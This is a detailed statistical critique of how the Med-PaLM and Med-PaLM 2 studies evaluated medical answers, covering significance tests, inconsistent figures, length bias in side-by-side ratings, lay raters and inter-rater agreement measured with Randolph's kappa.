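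A p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the observed one if an answer's source had no effect on its rating. The team estimated it with a permutation test. If the source has no effect, the labels "Med-PaLM" and "Med-PaLM 2" are interchangeable, so the team shuffled them among the answers 10,000 times, recalculated the difference each time, and counted how often it was at least as large as the real one, in either direction.

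The extra ratings for Med-PaLM 2 complicated the comparison. Three ratings of the same answer are less informative than single ratings of three different answers, because a bad answer is likely to get three bad ratings. The average of three ratings also varies less than a single rating. The 2023 preprint describes making the sources comparable by choosing one of the three ratings at random for each Med-PaLM 2 answer during the bootstrap and the permutation tests. In the methods section of the 2025 paper, Singhal and colleagues don't mention this step and say they kept all the ratings of an answer together, both when they resampled and when they shuffled.

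The published intervals for Med-PaLM 2 don't seem to be based on one rating per answer. Its interval for consensus runs from 89.0% to 94.3%, about as narrow as 420 independent ratings would give. With one rating per answer, it would extend about 4.6 points either way. The team may have used one rating per answer only in the tests. Med-PaLM 2's narrower intervals are therefore not good evidence that its quality was more consistent than that of the other sources.

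None of the differences between Med-PaLM 2 and physicians reached the conventional threshold of p < 0.05. Three differences between Med-PaLM 2 and Med-PaLM did, on correct reasoning, incorrect recall and incorrect reasoning, and the 2023 preprint reports them as significant. But if the two models were equally good and the axes were independent, at least one of the twelve tests would fall below 0.05 by chance about 46% of the time.

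The Bonferroni correction allows for this by dividing the threshold by the number of tests. For twelve tests, the threshold becomes about 0.004, and the smallest p-value in the table is 0.022. In the 2025 paper, Singhal and colleagues added that no difference was significant after this correction. They also removed a claim from the preprint's discussion that Med-PaLM 2 had "significantly improved performance" on missing content. The p-value for that comparison in the preprint's table is 0.427.

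The correction is strict when tests overlap, as these do, so there may still be a real improvement. Med-PaLM 2 scored higher than Med-PaLM on all six comprehension, recall and reasoning axes and on the two content axes. But a single physician rated each answer on all twelve axes, so a few poor Med-PaLM answers could have lowered its scores on several axes at once. Physicians also rated the two models in different rounds. On the adversarial questions, Med-PaLM 2 did better on every axis, which is stronger evidence of progress.

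Both versions of the paper describe the comparison on the 140 questions as "largely underpowered", meaning that it had too few answers to detect differences of the size observed. By a rough calculation, a study with 140 single ratings per source would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between a source that scores 93% and one that scores about 82%, even without the Bonferroni correction. Smaller gaps would be harder to detect, so a model could be noticeably worse than physicians without the study finding a significant difference.

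The 2025 paper also compares Med-PaLM 2 with two OpenAI models on 140 MultiMedQA questions. The OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 from December 2022 and GPT-4 from January 2024, are now several generations old. Physicians gave the models similar ratings on most axes. Singhal and colleagues write that Med-PaLM 2 was significantly safer, with a lower likelihood of harm and fewer signs of bias. The main text gives no percentages for this comparison and doesn't report whether the differences remained significant after correction for the number of tests.

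### Figures that do not match

The published percentages are inconsistent in several places, most visibly on harm. In the introduction to the 2022 preprint, Singhal and colleagues report that raters saw possible harm in 5.8% of Med-PaLM's answers and 6.5% of the physicians'. The figures are 5.9% and 5.7% in the results section, and 6.0% and 6.5% in an appendix caption. Med-PaLM's rate is therefore slightly lower than the physicians' in the introduction and appendix, but slightly higher in the results section.

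*Nature* reported that 5.9% of Med-PaLM's answers and 5.7% of the clinicians' answers were rated as potentially harmful. On the day *Nature* published the paper, BNN Bloomberg (2023) reported 5.8% and 6.5% instead and wrote that the model had outperformed the clinicians. The difference is about one answer in 140 for BNN Bloomberg's figures and less than one in 140 for *Nature*'s, so neither pair is evidence that one source was safer.

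Other discrepancies are smaller. The preprint gives Med-PaLM's agreement with the consensus as 92.6% in some places and 92.9% in others. It gives the rate of missing content as both 47.2% and 47.6% for Flan-PaLM, and as both 15.1% and 15.3% for Med-PaLM. The number of example answers used to tune Med-PaLM also changed from 40 in the preprint to 65 in *Nature*, although the main results stayed the same.

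Some of the percentages also cannot come from simply counting answers. For example, 92.6% falls between 129 of 140 answers (92.1%) and 130 (92.9%). *Nature* reports eighteen percentages for the three sources on consensus, harm, correct recall, the two content axes and bias, and only five match a whole number of answers out of 140.

Missing marks could explain this, because a share of 135 or 138 answers can take different values. Or the team may have printed the average of the bootstrap resamples instead of the share in the original data. With 100 resamples, that average would typically differ from the original share by a few tenths of a point. Resampling each category separately could also explain why some rows in the preprint don't add up to 100%. For example, the appendix lists 93.5% "yes" and 7.5% "no" for Med-PaLM's correct reasoning. Neither the preprint nor the main text of the *Nature*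 paper gives a reason.

The physicians' results also differ between the two studies. The share of their answers rated in the top category is lower on all twelve axes in the second study than the first study's figures imply. For example, the share with no harm is 92.9% instead of 94.3%, and the share with no inappropriate content is 97.1% instead of 98.6%. Each physician answer still had only one rating, so these appear to be the same ratings. Singhal and colleagues don't explain the change in the 2023 preprint or in the main text of the 2025 paper.

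Different treatment of missing marks could explain the difference. If two of the 140 marks were missing and 136 of the other 138 were in the best category, that category would make up 98.6% of the marks given but 97.1% of all the answers. This example shows only that the arithmetic is possible, and nothing in either paper confirms the explanation.

Med-PaLM's figures changed too, even though the second study explicitly reused its ratings from the first. The share of its answers rated as showing correct comprehension fell from 97.5% to 93.6%, and the share rated as showing correct reasoning fell from 93.5% to 91.4%. The change in reasoning affects one of the three differences that the 2023 preprint reported as significant. Med-PaLM 2 scored 97.4% on correct reasoning, 6.0 points above Med-PaLM's revised figure but only 3.9 above the original. With the original figure, the difference would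 probably have missed the 0.05 significance threshold even before any correction.

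## Why did side-by-side comparison favour Med-PaLM 2 over physicians?

When physicians rated answers one at a time, they gave Med-PaLM 2's and physicians' answers nearly the same marks. When they saw both answers to a question together, they judged Med-PaLM 2's closer to the medical consensus in 72.9% of pairs and the physician's closer in 11.8%. This is partly because raters comparing two answers can notice differences too small to change a separate mark. Length probably also contributed, since Med-PaLM 2 typically wrote more than twice as much as the physicians.

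### From twelve axes to nine

Singhal and colleagues ran the comparison on MultiMedQA 1066, and one physician judged each pair of answers. Because of display faults, the raters could not review eight of the pairs that included a physician's answer, which left 1,058.

The form for rating answers independently had six axes for comprehension, recall and reasoning. For the side-by-side comparison, the team merged these into three questions, one per ability, such as which answer showed better recall of knowledge. They reworded the other six axes as comparisons, for a total of nine questions.

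Singhal and colleagues meant each merged question to cover both successes and failures. But the bracketed notes explaining these questions to raters mention only successes. The note on recall reads "mention of a relevant and/or correct fact", so a rater who followed it closely would favour the answer with more correct facts, even if that answer also contained more mistakes.

The table gives the percentage of pairs in which raters chose each answer. They picked the better answer on the first four axes and the worse one on the last five, so a lower percentage is better on those five.

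| Which answer… | Med-PaLM 2 | Physician | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| better reflects the medical consensus | 72.9 | 11.8 | 15.3 |
| shows better reading comprehension | 56.9 | 9.6 | 33.5 |
| shows better recall of knowledge | 80.1 | 8.8 | 11.2 |
| shows better reasoning | 73.0 | 8.4 | 18.6 |
| contains more inaccurate or irrelevant content | 26.6 | 14.1 | 59.4 |
| omits more important information | 6.3 | 64.0 | 29.7 |
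| is more biased for a demographic group | 1.3 | 4.3 | 94.3 |
| could cause more severe harm | 6.4 | 41.8 | 51.8 |
| is more likely to cause harm | 6.7 | 44.5 | 48.8 |

All nine differences are too large for the choice of questions to explain (p < 0.001). Med-PaLM 2 did worse than the physicians on one axis, inaccurate or irrelevant content. Its widest lead was on recall, where it had no lead in the independent ratings.

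Med-PaLM 2 also beat its predecessor, Med-PaLM, by smaller margins. Raters judged Med-PaLM 2's answer closer to the consensus in 57.3% of pairs and Med-PaLM's in 21.5%. They thought Med-PaLM's answer more likely to cause harm in 35.1% of pairs and Med-PaLM 2's in 14.8%. The difference on inaccurate or irrelevant content (18.4% against 21.5%) could easily be due to chance, and the one on bias (1.9% against 3.6%, p = 0.027) would not be significant after correcting for nine tests. Singhal and colleagues therefore overstate the result in a figure caption in their 2025 paper, where they write that physicians consistently preferred Med-PaLM 2 on every dimension.

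### What "eight of nine axes" means

The abstracts of both versions of the paper report that physicians preferred Med-PaLM 2's answers to physicians' answers on eight of nine axes. This sounds like an overall preference, but the form had no question about which answer was better overall. (A small pilot in the 2025 paper did ask raters which answer was most useful, and there they preferred specialists' answers to the model's.)

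Counting axes also gives each one the same weight. On bias, raters picked the physician's answer as more biased about 46 times and Med-PaLM 2's about 14 times, and called the other 998 pairs a tie. This counts as one win for Med-PaLM 2, the same as its win on consensus, where raters chose a side in 85% of pairs. A tie was also the most common result on both harm axes.

The eight wins are not independent evidence, because the same physician judged a pair on all nine axes. A single missing warning could make an answer lose on omission, consensus and both kinds of harm. A general impression that one answer is better can also affect how a physician judges particular qualities, which psychologists call a halo effect.

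One example that Singhal and colleagues print may show a rater favouring an answer for its length. Asked whether incontinence can be cured, Med-PaLM wrote three sentences, which listed medication, surgery and changes in behaviour as treatments and said that a cure depends on the cause and severity. Med-PaLM 2 wrote six, adding a definition, some causes and advice to see a doctor. The rater preferred Med-PaLM 2's answer on every axis except bias, which was a tie. Med-PaLM's answer has no obvious error, yet the rater chose it as the one with more inaccurate or irrelevant content. In another printed pair, there was good reason to reject the shorter answer, because Med-PaLM wrote that there is no cure for typhoid and then, in the same sentence, named antibiotics that cure it.

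On the ninth axis, raters picked Med-PaLM 2's answer as the one with more unsuitable content nearly twice as often as they picked the physician's. This matters more than the headline result suggests, because an answer with better recall, reasoning and completeness could still be the worse one to act on if the unsuitable content were a wrong dose.

### How can a safe answer be "more likely to cause harm"?

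Independent raters had marked 97.1% of the physicians' answers to the 140 questions as having a low likelihood of harm. That is consistent with the result on the larger set, where raters judged the physician's answer more likely to cause harm in 44.5% of pairs.

Suppose that acting on a physician's answer would hurt 2 readers in 10,000, and acting on Med-PaLM 2's would hurt 1 in 10,000. A rater who perceived these risks perfectly would mark every answer "low" when seeing them one at a time, but when seeing them in pairs could choose the physician's answer as the more likely to cause harm every time. An independent rating depends on whether the risk exceeds a threshold, while a pairwise rating depends only on which risk is greater. The percentage of pairs therefore measures how consistently raters favoured one side, not the size of the difference. Allowing raters to call a tiny difference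 a tie reduces this problem a little, but each rater has to decide what counts as tiny.

In many of the real pairs, raters must have chosen the physician's answer as the more harmful even though a physician judging it alone would probably have called the risk low. Raters called the physician's answer more likely to cause harm in about 471 pairs. If the share of physicians' answers graded other than "low" was the same as on the 140 questions, only about 31 answers in the larger set would have received such a grade. That leaves at least 440 pairs in which the answer chosen as more harmful would probably have been graded "low" on its own.

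This magnifying effect can't be the whole explanation, because the independent ratings on harm showed no difference in Med-PaLM 2's favour to magnify. The independent ratings on missing content were also nearly equal, but when raters compared answers in pairs, they judged the physician's answer to be missing more ten times as often as Med-PaLM 2's.

A sample of 140 questions could have missed a modest real difference. Reading two answers together also probably changed what raters noticed. A physician reading a brief answer about listeria may not think of pregnancy. If the answer beside it mentions pregnancy, the omission and the harm it might do become obvious. When raters scored answers independently, they couldn't check a short answer against a longer one.

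Seeing a long answer beside a short one helps raters notice what the short one leaves out. In one way this is an advantage of the pairwise method, since the omissions are real even if no one notices them. But the short answer is much less useful for spotting false statements in the long one.

### How much longer were the answers?

For the 140 questions, the longest physician answer had 615 characters and the median Med-PaLM 2 answer had 794, so more than half of Med-PaLM 2's answers were longer than any physician's. The preprint doesn't give answer lengths for the full set of 1,066 questions.

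The physicians had little reason to write more. They were writing for a lay reader, and according to the preprint, their instructions included no examples of high- or low-ranking answers. Med-PaLM 2's training, however, included 64 examples from the same three consumer datasets.

Singhal and colleagues acknowledge in both versions that longer answers may have improved the models' results, in independent and pairwise ratings alike. They don't report a test of this in the preprint or in the main text of the 2025 paper, but their results hint at an effect of length. Med-PaLM 2's median answer was about 457 characters longer than the physicians', twice its margin over Med-PaLM's (about 229). Its lead on omissions was also twice as large against physicians (58 percentage points) as against Med-PaLM (29 points), and its leads on recall and reasoning were nearly twice as large.

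In the independent ratings, physicians had scored higher than Med-PaLM on all three of these qualities, so they should have been harder for Med-PaLM 2 to beat. Two comparisons are too few to establish a trend, and the physicians' answers may have differed from the models' in style as well as length. Still, the order of the results fits answer length better than it fits the independent ratings.

Adjusting for length afterwards would be difficult even with the full data, because the adjustment needs pairs in which the physician wrote the longer answer, and there would be very few of them.

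### Studies that take length into account

Later researchers have had better data for separating length from quality. Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*, had 149 US physicians compare answers from four AI systems in blinded pairs, and then split the results by which answer was longer. On accuracy and completeness, every system won more often than it lost when its answer was the longer one. That includes OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which had the worst overall result on accuracy and had written the shorter answer in 83.4% of its pairs. Physicians' views on the quality of an answer's sources depended much less on length, so they were not simply choosing the longer text every time. (OpenEvidence, the company behind the top-rated system, ran the survey, though this seems unlikely to have produced the pattern with length.)

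Longer answers should be more complete, but they aren't necessarily more accurate. The result on accuracy therefore looks more like a bias towards length, although the longer answers may also have been more careful.

A more direct test is to vary the length of answers from the same writer. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) did this by asking two models for concise, default or detailed responses to 406 clinical scenarios. Median length rose from 505.5 to 1,904.5 characters for one model and from 823.5 to 2,518.5 for the other. Both models' scores rose with length, although their medical knowledge had not changed. Similarly, a physician who wrote three sentences for the Med-PaLM studies may have known everything in Med-PaLM 2's longer answer.

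Length can sway language models used as judges in cruder ways. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, describe an experiment by Alvarez-Arenas and colleagues in which such judges still gave high scores to long responses paired with unrelated questions. A physician would presumably notice an answer to the wrong question, so this is more a warning about automatic judging than about the Med-PaLM 2 ratings.

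Other results count against length as the main explanation. In *Blinded Multi-Rater Comparative Evaluation of a Large Language Model and Clinician-Authored Responses* (Guo, Lai and colleagues, 2026), six senior UK diabetes clinicians answered questions about patients' glucose readings. They then rated one another's answers and those of a system built on GPT-5.1, without knowing the source of each answer. The system's answers averaged 4.37 out of 5 and were 211 words long on average, while the clinicians' answers averaged 3.58 and 73 words. After adjusting for word count, Guo and colleagues found no significant link between length and overall quality. The system also scored higher than each of the six clinicians, including one whose answers averaged 191 words.

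This is useful evidence, but the adjustment depends heavily on that one clinician, because the other five averaged only about 49 words. The lack of a significant link among so few writers doesn't rule one out.

In *Human vs. artificial intelligence*, physicians outperformed ChatGPT on real questions about drug treatment even though their answers were shorter, with a median of 77 words against 186. But the evaluators almost always recognised the chatbot's answers, so a dislike of machine-written text could have cancelled out any preference for length. Together with the diabetes study, this makes it unlikely that length alone decides how physicians judge an answer, even if longer answers often do better.

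### When a longer answer is a better one

The extra words in a longer answer are often useful to the reader, for example when they describe more warning signs, so a preference for longer answers isn't necessarily a bias. If raters preferred Med-PaLM 2's answers because they contained more useful information, adjusting for length would also remove a real advantage.

Patients seem to agree that physicians can be too brief. In *Comparative Analysis of Large Language Model and Physician-Generated Responses*, patients rated the length of answers to questions about weight-loss surgery from 1 (far too short) to 5 (far too long). They gave the physicians' answers 2.4 and the model's 3.4, which is slightly too long but closer to the ideal of 3. They also rated the model's answers more complete, at 4.5 against 3.4.

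Physicians who have to put their names to an answer may prefer it shorter. *Editing with AI* (2025) found that longer answers to patients' questions tended to be more complete, but that doctors given a model's draft to edit usually cut it, from an average of about 356 characters to 264. A rater comparing two answers has no such reason to value brevity, and none of the nine axes measured how easy an answer was to read. Padding could count against an answer only on the axis for inaccurate or irrelevant content.

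Med-PaLM 2 probably lost on that axis partly because its answers were longer. Raters judged which answer contained more unsuitable content, not which had a higher proportion of it, and a longer answer has more room for error. Accuracy may also decline as a text goes on. *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (2025) reviews several studies in which longer outputs were less precise or later passages had more errors, and one in which longer descriptions had no more invented content.

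The comparison with Med-PaLM is good evidence that Med-PaLM 2 is an improvement. Med-PaLM 2's median answer was 40% longer than Med-PaLM's, yet raters did not find more inaccurate or irrelevant content in its answers.

Chatbots still write longer answers than physicians. In *Comparison of Emotional Content in Text Responses From Physicians and AI Chatbots*, Gemini averaged 889 words per response, ChatGPT 477 and physicians 194, and the physicians' responses were the easiest to read by a standard formula. Researchers could avoid most of the difficulty by fixing the length in advance. They could ask physicians for about 800 characters or the model for about 340, neither of which Singhal and colleagues tried, and have raters compare the answers in the same way.

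## What did lay raters judge, and how did their verdicts differ?

The answers in both studies were meant for ordinary readers, so the team also had lay raters judge them. In the first study, lay raters found physicians' answers more helpful than Med-PaLM's, although physicians had rated the two sets of answers about equally on scientific consensus and harm. In the second study, lay raters found Med-PaLM 2's answers far more helpful than Med-PaLM's.

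### The two questions

Lay raters judged how well each answer addressed the intent of the question and how helpful it was to the user. The form's examples of help included enabling the user to draw a conclusion and clarifying the next steps. The first study's detailed results list two verdicts on intent (the answer addressed the query or did not) and three on helpfulness ("helpful", "somewhat helpful" and "not helpful").

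The second question is harder for an answer to do well on. If someone asks how serious atrial fibrillation is, the reply "It can be very serious" addresses their question but doesn't help them decide whether to see a doctor this week.

### Who were the raters?

The first study had five lay raters, all in India, and each answer was rated by only one of them. If they shared the 420 answers evenly, each rated 28 from each source. One strict rater who marked down half of their 28 answers from one source would lower that source's score by 10 percentage points, compared with about 6 for an equally strict physician on the physician panel.

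Singhal and colleagues report that the second study's pool had six people, again all in India. They were four women and two men, aged 18 to 44. Two had high school diplomas, three had graduate degrees (which in India often means a first degree) and one had postgraduate experience. Conditions such as atrial fibrillation and macular degeneration mostly affect people older than these raters.

None of the raters had asked the questions themselves, so they had to guess the intent from the wording. The team had collected most of the questions from a search engine's suggestions, so those had no particular asker to consult. Someone who types "Is blood in phlegm serious?" after coughing up blood probably wants to know whether to go to hospital, while a student typing the same words may want a list of causes. A rater who imagined the student could call an answer helpful even if it would frustrate the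 patient.

In *Nature*, Singhal and colleagues acknowledge that differences in health literacy may have affected the ratings. They suggest studying how lay raters' education, illnesses, and experience of health care and caring for others influence their judgments. The team had five or six lay raters, too few to separate these influences.

### Physicians' answers were more helpful than Med-PaLM's

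In the first study, lay raters found 60.6% of Flan-PaLM's answers helpful, 80.3% of Med-PaLM's and 91.1% of the physicians'. The shares they judged to address the question's intent were much closer, at 90.8%, 94.4% and 95.9%.

Med-PaLM and the physicians differed by 10.8 points on helpfulness, with a sampling margin of about 8, so the choice of questions probably doesn't explain the difference. On intent they differed by only 1.5 points, well within the margin of about 5. Tuning Flan-PaLM into Med-PaLM raised helpfulness by almost 20 points, about twice the margin, but the 3.6-point gain on intent could be due to chance. These margins don't account for differences between raters, which could matter a lot with a panel of five.

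An answer can be correct and safe without being much use, so physicians could rate Med-PaLM level with doctors on consensus and harm while lay raters found it less helpful. When asked what night sweats indicate, Med-PaLM replied that they are common and usually harmless but can be a sign of serious illness if they persist. It listed infection, anxiety, menopause and cancer among the possible causes, and advised people with persistent night sweats to see a doctor. A physician would find little to object to in this answer, but a reader learns almost nothing from it about how to tell one cause from another.

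The two groups may also have noticed some of the same faults. Physician raters found inappropriate or incorrect content in far more of Med-PaLM's answers than of those written by physicians, and lay readers can often tell when part of an answer is irrelevant.

Med-PaLM's answers were typically much longer than the physicians', so a preference for length can't explain why lay raters found them less helpful. Later studies have often found the opposite. *Impact of Large Language Model–Based AI Tools on Physician-Patient Communication*, a systematic review from 2026, reports that patients often appreciated the extra detail in AI answers, although physicians matched or beat the AI in some specialised areas. Extra detail presumably helps only when it is relevant, and later models may be better at judging what is relevant.

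### How can the same model score 80% and 17%?

In the second study, lay raters judged 64.3% of Med-PaLM 2's answers "extremely helpful", compared with 17.1% of Med-PaLM's. They judged that 89.3% of Med-PaLM 2's answers and 73.6% of Med-PaLM's directly addressed the intent of the question. Singhal and colleagues report that both differences are significant (p ≤ 0.002), and both would remain significant after correction for two tests.

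Med-PaLM's helpfulness score fell from 80.3% to 17.1% between the two studies, although the questions were the same. The main reason is probably that the studies used different cut-offs for the lowest rating that counts as a success. The next table shows the percentage of answers that pass at three cut-offs. The first row combines the first study's "helpful" and "somewhat helpful" ratings, and the last row comes from the second study.

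| Lowest rating counted | Flan-PaLM | Med-PaLM | Physicians | Med-PaLM 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Somewhat helpful | 87.0 | 96.4 | 98.1 | not reported |
| Helpful | 60.6 | 80.3 | 91.1 | not reported |
| Extremely helpful | not reported | 17.1 | not reported | 64.3 |

A lenient cut-off makes the sources look alike. If "somewhat helpful" is enough, Med-PaLM is less than 2 points behind the physicians, instead of almost 11. A strict cut-off can show more of the differences between good answers, but it also counts a decent answer the same as a useless one. Med-PaLM 2's score in the last row is nearly four times Med-PaLM's, but that doesn't mean its answers were four times as helpful.

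The choice of cut-off can even reverse a ranking. In *Application of AI Chatbot in Responding to Asynchronous Text-Based Messages*, a panel of patients used a five-step scale to rate how complete physicians' and a chatbot's replies to people with cancer were. For messages about patient education, physicians' replies were rated "fully complete" more often than the chatbot's (11.2% of ratings versus 5.8%), but the chatbot's replies were more often rated at least "moderately complete" (94.8% versus 84.3%). Over the whole scale, the difference was not significant (p = 0.08).

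Publishing the number of ratings at each point on the scale avoids the problem, and clear instructions to raters also help. *Evaluating the Utility of Personal Health Records in Personalized Health AI* (2026) uses a five-point scale, from "not at all helpful" to "extremely helpful", and its rubric specifies a low rating for a response that is "safe but entirely generic". Under that instruction, a rater would have had good reason to give Med-PaLM's answer about night sweats a low rating.

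The last row has no entry for physicians because the second study's published lay results cover only the two models. Those results therefore don't show whether lay people would have agreed with the physician raters who favoured Med-PaLM 2's answers over physicians' answers.

### Did lay people rate Med-PaLM's answers again?

The stricter cut-off may not explain the whole drop. Med-PaLM's score on intent also fell, from 94.4% to 73.6%, and the first study's results list only two verdicts for intent, which leaves no room for a stricter cut-off.

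In both versions of the second paper, Singhal and colleagues write that they took Med-PaLM's ratings from the first study. If that includes the lay ratings, the first study's form must have had more options than its results show. The reported "helpful" category would then have included answers rated "extremely helpful", and answers that addressed the intent only indirectly would have counted as addressing it. The wording of the questions, "how well" and "how helpful", would suit a graded scale.

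Some evidence counts against this explanation. In *Nature*, Singhal and colleagues already described the 94.4% as answers "directly addressing" the intent, almost the same label they later gave the 73.6%. The second study also had a pool of six lay raters instead of five, so new people may have re-rated Med-PaLM's answers, perhaps with a revised form. Neither the preprint nor the main text of the 2025 paper explains the change.

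The comparison between the two models depends partly on which explanation is right. If the team reused the old ratings, a more generous second panel could account for part of Med-PaLM 2's lead. If lay people rated Med-PaLM's answers again alongside Med-PaLM 2's, the comparison is fairer, but the fall from 80.3% to 17.1% may partly reflect stricter raters. The 47-point lead on helpfulness is probably too large for the panel alone to explain, but the 16-point lead on intent is less secure.

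The number of ratings is also uncertain. According to the preprint, three raters judged each answer in every new round of rating. But the interval for Med-PaLM 2's helpfulness, from 56.4% to 72.1%, is as wide as it would be with only 140 ratings. The team may have used one rating per answer for this interval, as it says it did in some other calculations.

### What can a lay reader judge?

Lay raters are well placed to judge whether an answer is clear, which none of the twelve physician axes measured. For example, the physician's answer about untreated listeria mentions meningitis and septicaemia without explaining them, while Med-PaLM's answer explains in brackets that meningitis is an infection of the lining of the brain and that sepsis is a severe infection affecting the whole body. A reader with no medical training can judge better than a doctor whether those explanations are needed.

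Lay raters can also see when an answer strays from the question or leaves the next step unclear. They can catch some errors too, such as Med-PaLM's claim that typhoid has no cure, which appears in a sentence that also names the antibiotics that cure it. But most factual errors don't contradict the rest of the answer. A reader who doesn't know that listeria is dangerous in pregnancy won't notice that both answers omit it. A confident wrong answer can also do well on the helpfulness question, because it lets the reader draw a conclusion and makes the next steps clear.

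Two later studies suggest that lay people often miss errors of this kind. In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (2024), participants rated low-accuracy AI answers an average of 4.06 for trustworthiness and doctors' answers 3.85, a difference that was not significant. High-accuracy AI answers scored only slightly higher, at 4.26. Completeness ratings followed a similar pattern, with 3.77 for low-accuracy AI answers, 3.55 for doctors' answers and 4.03 for high-accuracy AI answers.

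*Doctor ChatGPT, Can You Help Me?*, also from 2024, compared patients' and physicians' ratings of the same 100 ChatGPT answers. Physicians flagged 16 as potentially harmful. Patients found those 16 as useful and empathetic as the rest, while physicians rated them significantly lower for usefulness and correctness. In 15 of the 16 cases, only one of three specialists had flagged the answer, so some of the flags may have been overcautious. With so few flagged answers, the study could also have missed a small difference in the patients' ratings.

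Lay people don't accept everything a chatbot writes. The panel in the cancer study rated the chatbot and the physicians about equally trustworthy on patient education. But on messages about medical decisions, 49.3% of the ratings of the chatbot's replies were "not trustworthy" or "slightly trustworthy", compared with 6.7% for physicians. The patients may have been reacting to vague or incomplete replies rather than to mistakes, since they also rated the chatbot's replies on these messages much less complete than the physicians'.

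Patients may also have doubts about AI in general. In *Patients' perception towards large language models in otorhinolaryngology, head and neck surgery*, a 2026 survey at one ear, nose and throat centre, patients rated chatbots' health answers lower for medical accuracy (median 4) than for comprehensibility (median 5). They rated chatbots as a whole, so the result doesn't show that they could tell which particular answers were wrong.

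Researchers can allow for these limits by giving each group the questions it is equipped to answer. In *Can "AI" Be a Doctor?* (2026), patients rated how easy responses were to understand, how supportive the tone was and whether they would trust the response in a real medical situation, while medical professionals rated clinical accuracy. The Med-PaLM studies divided the work similarly, so readers need both groups' results to judge the answers. A wrong answer is more dangerous if lay people find it "extremely helpful", because they are more likely to act on it. Physicians saw possible harm in 6.7% of their ratings of Med-PaLM 2's answers to the same 140 questions. The published results don't show how many of the answers that physicians considered possibly harmful were ones lay raters found extremely helpful.

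## Where did raters disagree, and how was agreement measured?

Disagreement between raters can't be measured for most of the Med-PaLM ratings, because only one panel member judged each answer or pair of answers. Singhal and colleagues expected that showing two answers together would reduce differences between raters, but they acknowledge that they did not assess how much preferences varied between raters. Physicians judged that Med-PaLM 2's answers reflected medical consensus better than physicians' answers in 72.9% of comparisons. Every rater may have favoured the model about equally often, or some may have nearly always favoured it while others had no preference.

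In the second study, three physicians rated each of Med-PaLM 2's answers to the 140 questions. The team reports high agreement on ten of the twelve axes and somewhat lower agreement on the other two, which covered missing content and content that an answer shouldn't contain. But the physicians gave nearly all the answers the top mark. On most axes, that alone produces a high score on the team's measure of agreement, whether or not the physicians agreed about which answers were bad.

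### The only agreement analysis

Singhal and colleagues measured agreement with Randolph's kappa, which equals 1 when raters agree completely. They call agreement very good on ten axes, where kappa was above 0.8, and good on the two content axes, where it was above 0.6. Their text gives only these thresholds, but a supplementary chart plots the value for each axis.

They describe no analysis of agreement among lay raters, although they say three lay people rated each answer in every new round. They also describe none for the 240 adversarial questions, where four physicians rated each answer. Measuring agreement on those answers would have been more informative, because their quality varied more. Physicians marked Med-PaLM 2's answers as aligned with the consensus in 76.9% of ratings on the adversarial questions, compared with 91.7% on the 140 ordinary ones.

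### How Randolph's kappa works

Two physicians who tossed coins to choose between "yes" and "no" would agree half the time. A kappa statistic subtracts this kind of accidental agreement. Randolph's version is

κ = (Po − 1/k) / (1 − 1/k)

where Po is the observed agreement and k is the number of categories. The observed agreement is the share of rater pairs who gave the same mark. Three raters make three pairs, so a unanimous answer has three matching pairs out of three, and an answer with one dissenter has one out of three. The term 1/k is the agreement that raters would reach by choosing at random, with every category equally likely.

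Suppose the three physicians rate 140 answers on a yes-or-no axis, and they all agree on 126 and split two to one on the other 14. The observed agreement is (126 + 14/3)/140, or 93.3%, and kappa is (0.933 − 0.5)/0.5, or 0.87.

Under this formula, more categories make accidental matches less likely, so the same rate of agreement gives a higher kappa. If pairs of raters agree 80% of the time, kappa is 0.60 with two categories, 0.70 with three and 0.75 with five. The physicians' form had two options on some axes, three on others and five for the extent of harm. In describing the analysis, Singhal and colleagues don't say whether they calculated kappa with all these options or first merged everything below the top mark, as they did for the published percentages.

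With two categories, a kappa between 0.6 and 0.8 means that two physicians rated the same answer differently 10% to 20% of the time. The three physicians would then have disagreed on between 21 and 42 of the 140 answers on each of the two content axes.

### High agreement without shared judgement

Raters can reach a kappa above 0.8 without reading the answers, as a calculation that is in neither version of the paper shows. On the bias axis, 97.1% of the ratings of Med-PaLM 2's answers were "no bias". Suppose three raters each marked "no bias" at random 97.1% of the time, without reading anything. Any two of them would both mark "no bias" on 94.3% of answers and both mark "bias" on about 0.1%, so they would agree 94.4% of the time. Kappa would then be (0.944 − 0.5)/0.5, or 0.89, which counts as very good agreement.

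The kappa for the actual ratings could hardly have been lower. Three physicians rated each of the 140 answers, and about 12 of the 420 ratings reported bias. If those 12 had fallen on 12 different answers, no two physicians would have agreed that an answer was biased, but kappa would still have been 0.89 because they would have agreed about all the other answers.

If physicians choose between two categories at random, kappa is (2p − 1)², where p is the share of ratings in the top category. It exceeds 0.8 when p is above about 94.7%, as it is on seven of the twelve axes. On those axes, kappa could not have fallen below 0.8 however the physicians had distributed their low marks.

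The next table repeats the calculation for every axis. The fourth column uses the number of options on the rating form and spreads the remaining ratings evenly over the lower categories. It assumes the form has at least three grades for likelihood of harm.

| Axis | Top-category share (%) | Kappa from random marking, two categories | Kappa from random marking, form's categories | Reported kappa |
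|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific consensus | 91.7 | 0.70 | 0.77 | Above 0.8 |
| Extent of harm | 93.3 | 0.75 | 0.84 | Above 0.8 |
| Likelihood of harm | 95.5 | 0.83 | 0.87 or more | Above 0.8 |
| Correct comprehension | 98.3 | 0.93 | 0.93 | Above 0.8 |
| Correct recall | 97.1 | 0.89 | 0.89 | Above 0.8 |
| Correct reasoning | 97.4 | 0.90 | 0.90 | Above 0.8 |
| Incorrect comprehension | 98.6 | 0.94 | 0.94 | Above 0.8 |
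| Incorrect recall | 93.3 | 0.75 | 0.75 | Above 0.8 |
| Incorrect reasoning | 96.2 | 0.85 | 0.85 | Above 0.8 |
| Inappropriate content | 90.0 | 0.64 | 0.72 | Above 0.6 |
| Missing content | 88.1 | 0.58 | 0.67 | Above 0.6 |
| Possible bias | 97.1 | 0.89 | 0.89 | Above 0.8 |

The reported threshold exceeds the random value in both columns only for scientific consensus and incorrect recall. On those axes, the physicians agreed somewhat about which answers were at fault. The same is true of the extent of harm if the team merged the five levels into two, but not if it kept all five. On the two content axes, the threshold of 0.6 is either close to the random values or far below them, so passing it is little evidence of shared judgement.

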